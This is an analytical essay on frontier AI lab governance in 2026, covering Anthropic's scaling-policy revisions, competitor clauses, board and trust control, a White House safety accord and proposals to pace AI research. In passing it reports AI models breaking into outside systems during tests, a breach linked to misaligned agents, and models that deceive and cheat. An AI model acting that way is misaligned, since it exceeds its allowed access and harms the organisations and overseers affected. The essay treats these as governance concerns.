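Two of the 2025 changes drew little attention but matter here. Anthropic had originally promised to work out the tests for ASL-4 before it trained a model that needed ASL-3, so that it would always know where the next limit lay. It dropped this promise in version 2.1, on the grounds that capabilities do not come grouped into levels. Version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the same month that Anthropic activated ASL-3. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting around its safeguards. This reasoning is plausible, but a security standard is not much of a constraint if the company can narrow it just as it takes effect.

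### What replaced the pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company expects to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every lab should do. The company kept its existing safeguards but removed the pledge to pause alone and the sequence of future safety levels. It moved the hardest requirements into a column of recommendations that it "cannot commit to following" alone.

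| If AI systems could | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every lab |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections, or better ones | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more dangerous |
| Help expert teams make new weapons of far greater power | Extend protections of that strength to more uses; advise governments on early detection | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security against theft by states |
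| Sabotage sensitive work, such as the training of later models | Report on the models' abilities, monitoring and risk | Make a strong argument that the systems won't do so in ways that raise the odds of a later catastrophe |
| Automate or greatly speed up AI research | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, test alignment and publish reports with outside review | Make a strong argument that covers states, malicious insiders and the AI systems themselves |

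The middle column mostly lists work that Anthropic promises to do, whereas the right-hand column lists results to be achieved. Anthropic can do all the work it plans for automated AI research and still be unable to show that a model is safe. The old pledge would have required it to stop at that point.

Version 3.0 also introduced two kinds of public document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists nonbinding goals that Anthropic will grade itself on. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, must give the company's assessment of the danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally. Anthropic has promised to admit it if its models pose a significant risk, even if they add little to the risk from rivals' models.

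The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and whether development or release goes ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers create the danger anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the report. In that case, the report must also compare the rivals' models and safeguards with Anthropic's, explain how that comparison affected the decision, and describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

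This gives directors a formal say on the argument that sceptics use against boards. The power is useful, but executives write the report and could avoid the vote by finding the risk acceptable without any comparison. As a simpler safeguard, Williams and Freund suggest requiring the board's approval before Anthropic releases any model above a certain capability level.

### The three competitor clauses

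A competitor clause makes a lab's obligations depend on what other developers do. Version 3.0 has three such clauses, in an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

The first applies if Anthropic is in the lead. If it has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it must have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release as long as necessary to get one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.

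The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong argument that its own risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed those competitors' safety and delay its work until it can.

The third applies if a single competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to match that safeguard, but will not necessarily delay anything.

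Neither of the first two clauses requires Anthropic to delay in the situation that people worry about most, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic must wait only if it has clear evidence that it is ahead or strong evidence that every competitor is being cautious, so when it is uncertain, it may go ahead. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies.

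The definition of "highly capable" narrows the clauses further. In version 3.0, the term described a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Neither duty to delay would apply to a model that could help people make biological weapons but could not speed up AI research that much.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps all three clauses but defines the term differently. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The alternative test is met if the rate of AI progress doubles, probably because of automation, and the doubling seems likely to lead to further acceleration. It would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but other obstacles kept overall progress steady. The duty to delay begins only once AI research is largely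 automated or accelerating sharply. Gan's two-country calculation, in which slowing down late backfired, gives some reason to worry about this timing.

Since version 3.1, the appendix has also stated that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the clauses do not cover. This at least makes clear to directors that the clauses do not limit them, though considering a pause commits Anthropic to very little. Anthropic called the change mostly a clarification.

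### Would the least careful labs set the pace?

Anthropic's reason for withdrawing the pledge includes nearly all of the sceptical argument. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to put safeguards in place while others went ahead without strong ones, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research. In a TIME interview quoted by Futurism, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone".

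Anthropic acknowledged in version 3.0 that this situation had not yet arisen. In forecasting it, Anthropic treated the next-fastest lab as if it were also the least careful, but a careless lab sets the pace only if it is near the front. Had Anthropic paused in February 2026, OpenAI and Google would probably have led the field, and both had safety frameworks modelled partly on Anthropic's. They may well have been less careful than Anthropic, but "the weakest protections" probably doesn't describe either. This objection would not apply to a pause long enough for less cautious developers to pass all three companies.

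Much depends on how long the pause would have lasted. OpenAI put its largest training run on hold for a little under six weeks in 2026 and stayed at the frontier. Anthropic was worried about a much longer pause. For its highest levels, it had in mind security that could stop the most capable state hackers. It cites a RAND report that calls such security "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. If Anthropic had reached that level on schedule, its pledge could have stopped it for years, with no way to end the pause on its own. That is a strong argument against the pledge as written.

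That argument is weaker as a case against pausing at all. Anthropic could have promised to stop for three months, publish its evidence, and resume if no other lab or government had responded. A leading lab might accept this, since it loses far less from a trial slowdown than it can from an open-ended promise in the earlier example based on Fudenberg and Koh's model.

The old policy also had a 2024 exception that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones, which is nearly the situation the company feared. Williams and Freund think that relying on this exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own models added little risk even when they added a lot. They have a point, but the temptation remains because version 3.0 also lets Anthropic go ahead on that argument. The main improvement is that the board and the trust must now approve it.

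Anthropic's difficulty measuring risk is better support for the change. It had expected its capability thresholds to be clear. In biology, though, its models now pass most of the quick tests, so it cannot show that the risk is low, but those results are not enough to show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such trials finish. A lab that stopped on evidence like this would have trouble convincing others to stop.

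Requiring a company to pause when a model crosses a threshold can also discourage honesty, because, as Williams and Freund explain, it gives the company a reason to find that the model hasn't crossed it. Removing the requirement may produce more candid risk assessments, which directors need. But directors also lose a credible way to show that Anthropic thinks the danger is serious. Williams and Freund doubt that a report admitting to high risk, published alongside the product, would have anything like the same effect as a pause.

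### What the board and the trust did

Under the policy's rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed version 3.0, and the board approved it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's announcement does not include a record of the vote, any mention of dissent or the trustees' advice. The trust had no veto, and the directors it had chosen did not yet form a majority of the board. Anthropic announced that majority only in April.

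The pledge's withdrawal in February 2026 is therefore a poor test of how a board controlled by public-interest directors would act. The months since are a little more informative. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since directors chosen by the trust became a majority, and versions 3.2 to 3.4 did not restore the pledge. The directors may have agreed with the reasons for dropping it.

The trustees did gain some powers in version 3.2. They can demand an outside review of any Risk Report and must approve the reviewers, and Anthropic has to brief them regularly on model training, tests and safeguards. Those powers could matter more than they seem to, because trustees who cannot judge a technical argument themselves can now send it to outside reviewers.

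The trust's main power is still over the board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted the trust because being a public benefit corporation does not make its directors answer to the public for how they weigh the public interest against profit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 to take the company public, the trust holds a special Class T share that lets it elect and remove directors who will make up a majority of the board's authorised seats. The share gives the trust no money and no general vote on other matters put to stockholders.

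The seven co-founders control most of those other matters. A company they own holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes, including the votes for every director the trust does not choose. Lichtenberg (2026) explains the details in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Public investors buy Class A shares, which can never hold more than 49.9% of the vote. If most of the founders cannot agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the public's. The founders' share lapses once their company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

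The trust can lose control of the board when one of its seats is vacant. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the seven board seats as they stood in early October, before the listing. The trust had the right to fill four of them, but one of those four was vacant. Its choices therefore held only three of the six occupied seats, and the chief executive could break a tie.

Outsiders also do not know exactly how safe the trust is from being overruled, because the trust agreement is not public. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes an original design in which the supermajority of stockholders needed to override the trustees would grow over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if employees join them. On that reading, investors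 who want faster development threaten the trust less than they did, and the trustees depend more on the founders' goodwill.

Mowshowitz also considers the trust a good-governance body rather than an AI safety body. Its four current members are Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the defence expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. People with these backgrounds may be very good at resisting pressure, but it is much less certain whether they would choose to hold back a model that Anthropic's own safety staff wanted to release.

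### Was Anthropic tied to the mast?

Semafor reported that a board member had contrasted the new flexible policy with "tying [ourselves] to the mast", as Odysseus did so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. If a director wrote this, it would be rare evidence of the board's thinking. But the closest match is in a public explanation by Karnofsky, who wrote that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to the mast. Karnofsky is an employee, and loops does not list him among the directors. Semafor probably misidentified him as a board member, although a director could have made the same comparison elsewhere.

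Critics object that Anthropic's staff had encouraged that impression. Mowshowitz reports that Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind them even if they later wanted to abandon it. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not defend the models against state-backed hackers. Hubinger now says he meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that Anthropic would never move them. Outsiders also took the pledge literally. In AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, co-director Sarah Myers West describes it as a promise to stop building systems that Anthropic could not control.

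Anthropic's directors could drop the pledge whenever they were persuaded that doing so was wise, so it never bound the company against a later change of mind. It was a public statement of intent that would be embarrassing to abandon. People who joined Anthropic or defended it because of the pledge can fairly complain that the company let them believe it was more than that.

The damage may extend to other labs' promises. Mowshowitz argues that the withdrawal makes it harder for labs to trust one another and for governments to trust labs. Under the formula from Askell and colleagues, a company has reason to lower its estimate of how likely a rival is to cooperate when that rival has just dropped a prominent pledge. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies would use the change as an excuse, though nobody has shown that a particular lab has done so.

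Defenders reply that keeping a bad promise would have been worse. Karnofsky thinks labs know too little to write rigid commitments they won't regret. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, admits that the company misjudged how the political environment would look by 2026. Even Habryka considers the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, though he insists that the company should face consequences for breaking its word. Mowshowitz prefers an open withdrawal to a quiet breach on the day of a release.

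That defence is convincing for the withdrawal in February 2026, but less so for the original pledge in 2023. If Anthropic wanted freedom to respond to competitors, it could have made that condition central to its pledge from the start. It would have received less credit for the promise, but changing it later would have done less harm.

### What happens if every lab waits for the others

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also made promises that depend on their rivals. The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company reduce its safeguards if it can confirm that another developer has released a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. The February 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework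 is looser. In it, Google warned that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

OpenAI's clause starts with full safeguards and lets the company relax them if another developer is careless, as Anthropic's old policy did. Anthropic's current clause starts with more modest promises and adds stronger ones if the company has a clear lead or its competitors are all careful. Both kinds of clause would keep labs careful if all of them already were. If none were, OpenAI's kind would still require a lab to start with strong safeguards, while Anthropic's would let every lab wait for another to strengthen its safeguards first.

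A company that launches a dangerous model with weak protections can also release several others from their obligations. OpenAI may then lower its safeguards to slightly above that company's level, Google may reconsider its own, and Anthropic no longer has to match careful competitors because not all of them are careful now. OpenAI's conditions would limit the decline in safeguards, but the worst lab near the frontier would still have a large influence on the rest.

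Even a group of careful labs might fail to satisfy Anthropic's second clause. Suppose four competitors are close to building highly capable models, and Anthropic has an 80% chance of obtaining strong evidence about each one's safety. If those chances are independent, it will have evidence for all four only about 41% of the time. In the other cases the clause requires no delay, even if every competitor is behaving well. Evaluators inside each lab would improve the chance of obtaining the evidence.

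In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms use conditional promises to restrain each other, but those firms can see each other clearly and begin by holding back. Labs that start from a lower standard and demand strong evidence before raising it are more likely to stay there. Semafor noted that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' involvement. In version 3.0, Anthropic recommends that third parties, preferably through national regulation, decide which developers must prove their systems safe and whether the proof is good enough. Under such a common rule, no lab would have to wait for another to go first.

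## The White House accord: a safety committee on every board

Labs that are waiting for one another to be careful need a way to coordinate. The closest they have come in the United States so far is an agreement of September 29, 2026, in which six companies each promised President Trump that a committee of its directors would oversee the safety of its most advanced models. If they keep the promise, the leading American labs will all have roughly the kind of board oversight that OpenAI has had since 2024. A careful board could then worry a little less that its rivals lack oversight. But the agreement does not limit how fast the labs move, and in Gan's model they keep racing.

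### The four layers

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI in general. Nvidia mainly sells chips, though it also trains its own models. Amazon and the Chinese labs did not sign, although *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, also met Trump that day.

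The accord calls for four layers of controls and audits, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The first is the company's own controls, which should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during both training and use, and cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. These controls should also keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways. An internal team then checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes a separate assessment.

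The fourth layer is an independent committee of the board of directors. It oversees the teams that run the controls and receives reports from them and from the internal and external auditors. It must also ensure that the company fixes the problems they identify.

The wording on hacking followed a run of accidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems during tests, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. At OpenAI, an early warning of the Hugging Face breach never got from one team to another. Directors who hear separately from three groups are less likely to miss a warning like that, as long as someone recognises the problem and reports it.

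### What the accord leaves out

In the accord, as quoted by Gan, the signatories say they are "committed to doing this", but a company that breaks its word faces no penalty. The accord has no deadline for setting up the committee or hiring the auditor, and it doesn't limit how fast labs may build stronger models. Companies may also keep their audit results private.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", which suggests he did not expect a court to enforce it. Rugaber and colleagues reported that he also spoke of naming someone to oversee the agreement and about ten people to a committee that would watch over the whole enterprise.

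The committee's powers are vague. The accord does not explicitly let directors stop a training run or a release. Directors might infer that power from their duty to ensure that the company fixes problems, which is hard to do if executives can release the model first. But if the chief executive disagreed, they would have no clause to cite. The accord extends the idea of OpenAI's safety committee to other companies without that committee's best-documented powers. OpenAI's agreements with Delaware and California let its committee halt releases and approve certain safety decisions.

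Earlier on the day of the accord, Trump had promised that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI, so it would be unfair to judge the accord as a failed attempt to slow the race. Mark Zuckerberg, who gave one of the fullest public explanations of the accord, has kept Meta out of calls for a slowdown. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, was more favourable, considering the accord in many ways a positive step toward a standard for self-regulation.

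### Safer labs that race faster

Audits might still slow the race as a side effect, if they led labs to do more safety work and therefore less of everything else. To examine this, Gan made every lab in the three-lab model described earlier spend a larger share of its computing power on safety.

| Share spent on safety | Share racing labs spend on capability research | Chance of catastrophe if labs race | Chance of catastrophe under a common rule on speed |
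|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Five times as much safety work cuts the risk by 21 percentage points, a large benefit if the numbers are anywhere near right. It also leads the labs to finish the takeoff period about two months sooner, according to the model's formulas. Once AI systems are safer, waiting another month reduces the risk by less, but the reward for beating the other labs is unchanged, so each lab moves computing power from customers to research.

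That response explains only part of the remaining risk. If the labs had kept their research at 50% while spending 25% on safety, the formulas imply a chance of catastrophe of about 46%. Speeding up therefore cancels about 8 of the 29 points by which the risk could have fallen. Most of the gap between 53.6% and 4.1% exists because the labs were already racing, and more safety work does not change their reasons for racing.

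Audits might instead make safety research more productive, for example by showing staff which controls fail. In the model, doubling that productivity would lower the risk to about 32% if labs kept to their old speed, but labs speed up, so the risk falls only to 44%.

A committee that audits safety but not pace could therefore do its job well while the race speeds up. If every control passes, executives might reasonably cite the results as grounds for starting the next training run sooner. Directors who want to prevent this need to consider the auditors' findings together with how much computing power goes into capability research and when the next large run will begin. The accord doesn't require this, but boards can still ask for the information.

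Repairs could slow the labs a little. If auditors found faults at all three labs and the repairs delayed each by a month, the chance of catastrophe in the model would drop from about 75% to 73%, and no lab would fall behind the others. But the labs might work faster afterwards to make up the time. If only one committee insisted on repairs, only its lab would lose the month, so every company has a reason to prefer a lenient auditor.

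Gan did not try to measure how well audits work. The model also leaves out single mistakes that an alert auditor might catch, such as a faulty sandbox. As a result, it probably understates how useful the accord is against own-lab risk.

### Who elects the committee

An independent committee is more useful if its members can safely disagree with management. Stock exchanges generally treat directors as independent if they do not work for the company and have no significant business ties to it. A founder who holds most of the votes can still elect those directors, and decline to re-elect them if they cause trouble.

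| Signatory | Who can elect a majority of the board |
|---|---|
| Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together, with slightly more than half the votes at its parent, Alphabet |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about three fifths of the votes |
| xAI | Elon Musk, who controls its parent, SpaceX |
| Nvidia | Ordinary shareholders, with one vote per share |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust |

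The founders of Alphabet and Meta own shares with ten votes each, while the public buys shares with one vote or none. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, must act together to control the company. Neither is chief executive, so a safety committee that disagreed with Sundar Pichai, who is, could at least appeal to them. At Meta and xAI, the person who controls the votes is also the chief executive, so a committee that disagreed with him would have nobody to appeal to.

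Founder control can also slow a company down. Zuckerberg could postpone a model for a year, and Meta's other shareholders could not vote him out. This protects him from much of the investor pressure that Tallarita thought would wear down a company's principles. But the restraint would come from Zuckerberg and last only as long as he wanted, so the committee would matter only when he was undecided.

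Meta has accepted a better design before. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator, settled a privacy case against the company, then called Facebook. The settlement required a board committee on privacy made up of independent members. A separate independent committee would nominate them, and only a supermajority could remove them. Meta, Google and xAI could each voluntarily give an AI safety committee the same protection. But Facebook accepted these terms from a regulator that could penalise it, which suggests that companies might not adopt them without that pressure.

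Directors at OpenAI and Anthropic have more protection, because no founder can elect or dismiss a majority of either board. Anthropic could fill its whole committee with directors the trust chose, even though its co-founders control most other shareholder votes. OpenAI's weakness is that the Foundation's board overlaps with the company's and some directors have commercial ties. Those ties are a reason for doubt, but they don't give any executive the power Zuckerberg has at Meta.

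It also matters what directors are supposed to protect. In Gan's model, risk falls sharply when labs count the danger to their rivals, but that result depends on every lab having directors with that aim. The accord puts a committee at every signatory without telling members to count harm to anyone outside the company. Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia are ordinary companies whose directors answer to shareholders, so a committee there could reasonably decide that its job was to prevent lawsuits and embarrassing accidents.

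### Putting the accord into practice

OpenAI had the least to do, because its committee predates the accord by more than two years. The company had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on the eve of the White House meeting, a step that the accord does not call for. In a television interview on the day of the meeting, Sam Altman said that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model", as Rugaber and colleagues reported.

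Anthropic had many of the parts of a board safety committee system, including regular risk reports and a way to have outsiders review them. Making a committee of directors responsible for following up on the findings would be a modest change.

At the other companies, a new committee could be anything from a serious check to a committee in name only. A board might simply add AI safety to the duties of its audit committee, whose members it chose for their knowledge of accounting. Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia describe their board committees in annual proxy statements to shareholders, usually sent in the spring. The 2027 statements should make it easier to compare who oversees AI safety at each company. The committees' charters will be more useful, because a charter can give a committee the right to delay a release, a budget for outside experts, and a duty to review the pace of research, none of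 which the accord provides.

### Would it make a common rule easier?

Zuckerberg called the accord "a start" and something the whole industry could agree on, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law. So even if the committees don't slow anyone now, they might make a later limit easier to enforce.

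The accord could make it easier for a government to cap the computing power used for capability research. A cap would require people inside each lab who could measure that computing power, auditors who could check the measurements, and somebody senior to hold responsible. The accord would create all of these posts if companies carry it out. Common standards would also help, because a regulator could compare labs' reports without first learning six different systems.

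Financial audits developed in a similar way. The New York Stock Exchange had required its listed American companies to have independent audit committees since the 1970s. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress built on that requirement in 2002 by making the committees directly responsible for hiring and overseeing outside auditors. The precedent is only partly encouraging, since Enron had an audit committee and Congress strengthened the rules only after the scandals.

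For now, the accord does little to help labs trust one another. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms hold back together when each can soon see whether the other has sped up. The accord's auditors examine safety controls, and they need not tell rivals or the public what they find. If the signatories also asked the auditors to verify research spending and exchange a short summary every month or two, each board would have some of the information it needs to slow down without fearing that a rival is secretly speeding up. The companies could arrange this at their regular meetings.

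Turning the accord into law as it stands would not be enough. Gan points out that this would make the four layers compulsory but leave every lab free to choose its speed. Such a law might even delay a limit on speed, if politicians felt they had dealt with the problem. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the accord as a decision to stick with self-regulation, so the committees may for some time replace rules rather than prepare for them.

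In Gan's model, the race disappears if every lab immediately publishes all its discoveries about capabilities, because no lab can then get ahead and each lab's research adds to a danger they all face equally. The labs slow to the pace that the best common rule would set, without anyone enforcing it. In practice, companies would publish late or withhold some discoveries, and foreign rivals would read whatever they released. The result still explains why sharing advice on safety controls doesn't change the race. A lab can share all of that advice and keep every discovery that gives it a lead.

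Regular meetings between competitors also carry a legal risk, because antitrust law restricts what they may agree on. Gan cites a law firm's warning that even the accord's standards meetings may raise antitrust concerns. He distinguishes agreements on safety or the pace of research from agreements on prices or output. Under US Justice Department guidance, qualifying research ventures and standard-setting are judged by weighing their benefits and harms, instead of being treated as automatically illegal. An agreement to hold back better products would probably attract closer scrutiny than one to audit them, so directors who want their companies to agree on the pace of research may need the government's help.

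## Proposals to set a common pace for all labs

In July 2026, more than a thousand people who work at the labs asked the US government for this kind of help in a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,386 signatures by September. They warned that automated AI research could advance capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories include Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta AI.

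The signatories asked the government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that would make a slowdown possible, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself. The request was modest, which probably helped attract so many signatures. Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no individual actor is willing to stop alone. That is a little too strong, since OpenAI held back its largest training run for several weeks that summer. Another signatory thought that pacing would work only if it was international, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

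Gan's three-lab model gives a rough idea of what coordination adds. Its formulas imply that if only one lab takes three months longer over the takeoff period, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 73%, and that lab's chance of winning the commercial prize falls from 33% to about 29%. If all three labs take the extra three months, which no single board can arrange, the chance of catastrophe falls to about 68% and each lab's chance of winning the prize stays the same.

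### Amodei's three steps

In September Amodei proposed a plan for pacing, meaning advancing slowly enough for safety work to keep up, without halting training. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). His second was the Hugging Face breach. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

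His plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone and asked governments to require it of other labs. Amodei said that some forms of coordination in the second step were legally difficult and would need government support.

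Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones of the time. Current models deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, so researchers have something to study, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Nobody has measured that benefit, and Gan's results also depend on it.

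Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed the plan within hours. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, dissented. The plan is not binding, so endorsing it required very little commitment.

### Five rules, and what Anthropic does without them

In November Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation. He still called a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The proposed rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The table compares these rules with what Anthropic does voluntarily.

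| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does alone |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Labs assess each frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents | Publishes regular Risk Reports |
| Testing and auditing | Agencies or licensed third parties test models; the government can block a release or a training run | Allows outside reviews, but gives the reviewers no power to block anything |
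| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders work inside each lab, as supervisors do at banks | Has begun working with some |
| Speed limit | Labs wait before a significantly more capable model helps to improve the next one; Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days | Waits 14 days |
| Pacing the frontier | A qualified agency blocks models that cross capability thresholds without matching safeguards | Has delayed its next pretraining run and paused general releases of new frontier models |

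Anthropic moved the pretraining run for its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to at least January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that no safety incident caused the delay. The company wants time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. It is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, on top of the dozens already moved. Its pause in releases will last until it has better classifiers for catching misuse.

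Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic can end any of them without breaking a promise. This description is more candid than the pledge Anthropic withdrew in February, but it gives rivals less to rely on.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares jumped on the news, and Parekh put the early rise at about 8%. One morning's trading is weak evidence of how shareholders would respond to a year's delay, but it should make directors sceptical of an executive who says investors will not tolerate a six-week delay.

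### How a speed limit would work

A waiting period would not stop research, because staff could go on using the previous model. Under Anthropic's own version they can also use the new model for safety and security work. The cost depends on how much better the new model is at research. Suppose that research goes *k* times as fast with the new model as with the old one. During a wait of *w* days, the lab gets through only as much work as the new model would have helped it do in *w*/*k* days. The delay is therefore

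w × (1 − 1/k)

If the new model doubles the speed of research, a 90-day wait delays the next generation by 45 days and a 14-day wait delays it by 7. If the model makes research ten times as fast, the delays are 81 days and about 13. The rule therefore slows labs most when AI is improving itself fastest, which is when people most need the time.

The formula also suggests why Anthropic can adopt its own version without falling far behind. Its wait delays each generation by at most 14 days. If American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei says, a lab that waited 90 days alone could lose its whole lead in one generation.

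If a waiting period applies only to "significantly" more capable models, a lab could avoid it by making several improvements, each too small to count. A regulator could prevent this by comparing every new model with the last one that completed the waiting period. Safety work is harder to separate from work that makes models more capable, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it better at research.

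### Thresholds or computing power

The fifth principle would give an agency the most power. In September Amodei suggested setting the pace either by limiting the computing power that labs spend on capability research or by blocking models that cross a capability threshold without matching safeguards. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Amodei now prefers thresholds because they reward a lab for making its models safer. Parekh says that thresholds combined with a power to block training come close to a licence to train.

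It would also revive much of Anthropic's abandoned pledge, except that every lab would have to stop and someone else would judge when. These changes address two problems with the original pledge, which were that a lab that stopped could fall behind and that it would be judging its own model with billions of dollars at stake.

Measurement would still be difficult, because an agency using Anthropic's biology tests would find them as inconclusive as the company did. Computing power is much easier to count, and in Gan's model a limit on research computing ends the race. A threshold rule might work best with a simple cap on computing as a fallback when the tests are inconclusive. Nvidia would be harder to persuade to accept this combination, since a cap could directly reduce its sales.

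### OpenAI's proposal and the dispute over perplexity

Hours after Amodei published his rules on November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman signed OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want labs to agree on limits to how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a lab would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it was vastly beyond human understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

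The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman argue that shared rules would keep careful labs from falling behind, and add that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

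That is fair to the post, but not quite fair to the company. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) had already set out OpenAI's support for mandatory national safety rules and shared standards for when development should slow or stop. OpenAI has asked for a law but has not yet said that it should enforce these particular limits.

OpenAI suggests perplexity as a yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. The model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*) over a long text, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right token a one-in-four chance has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4.

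Perplexity changes smoothly as models improve, and it reflects better training methods as well as bigger computers. Someone at METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), thought it much better than computing power alone for that reason, though perhaps not exactly the right measure.

Kaplan (2026) replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed OpenAI's figures, published Anthropic's own and said he was eager to collaborate. He also objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that labs could easily game it, and that a limit based on it would push them toward more reinforcement learning.

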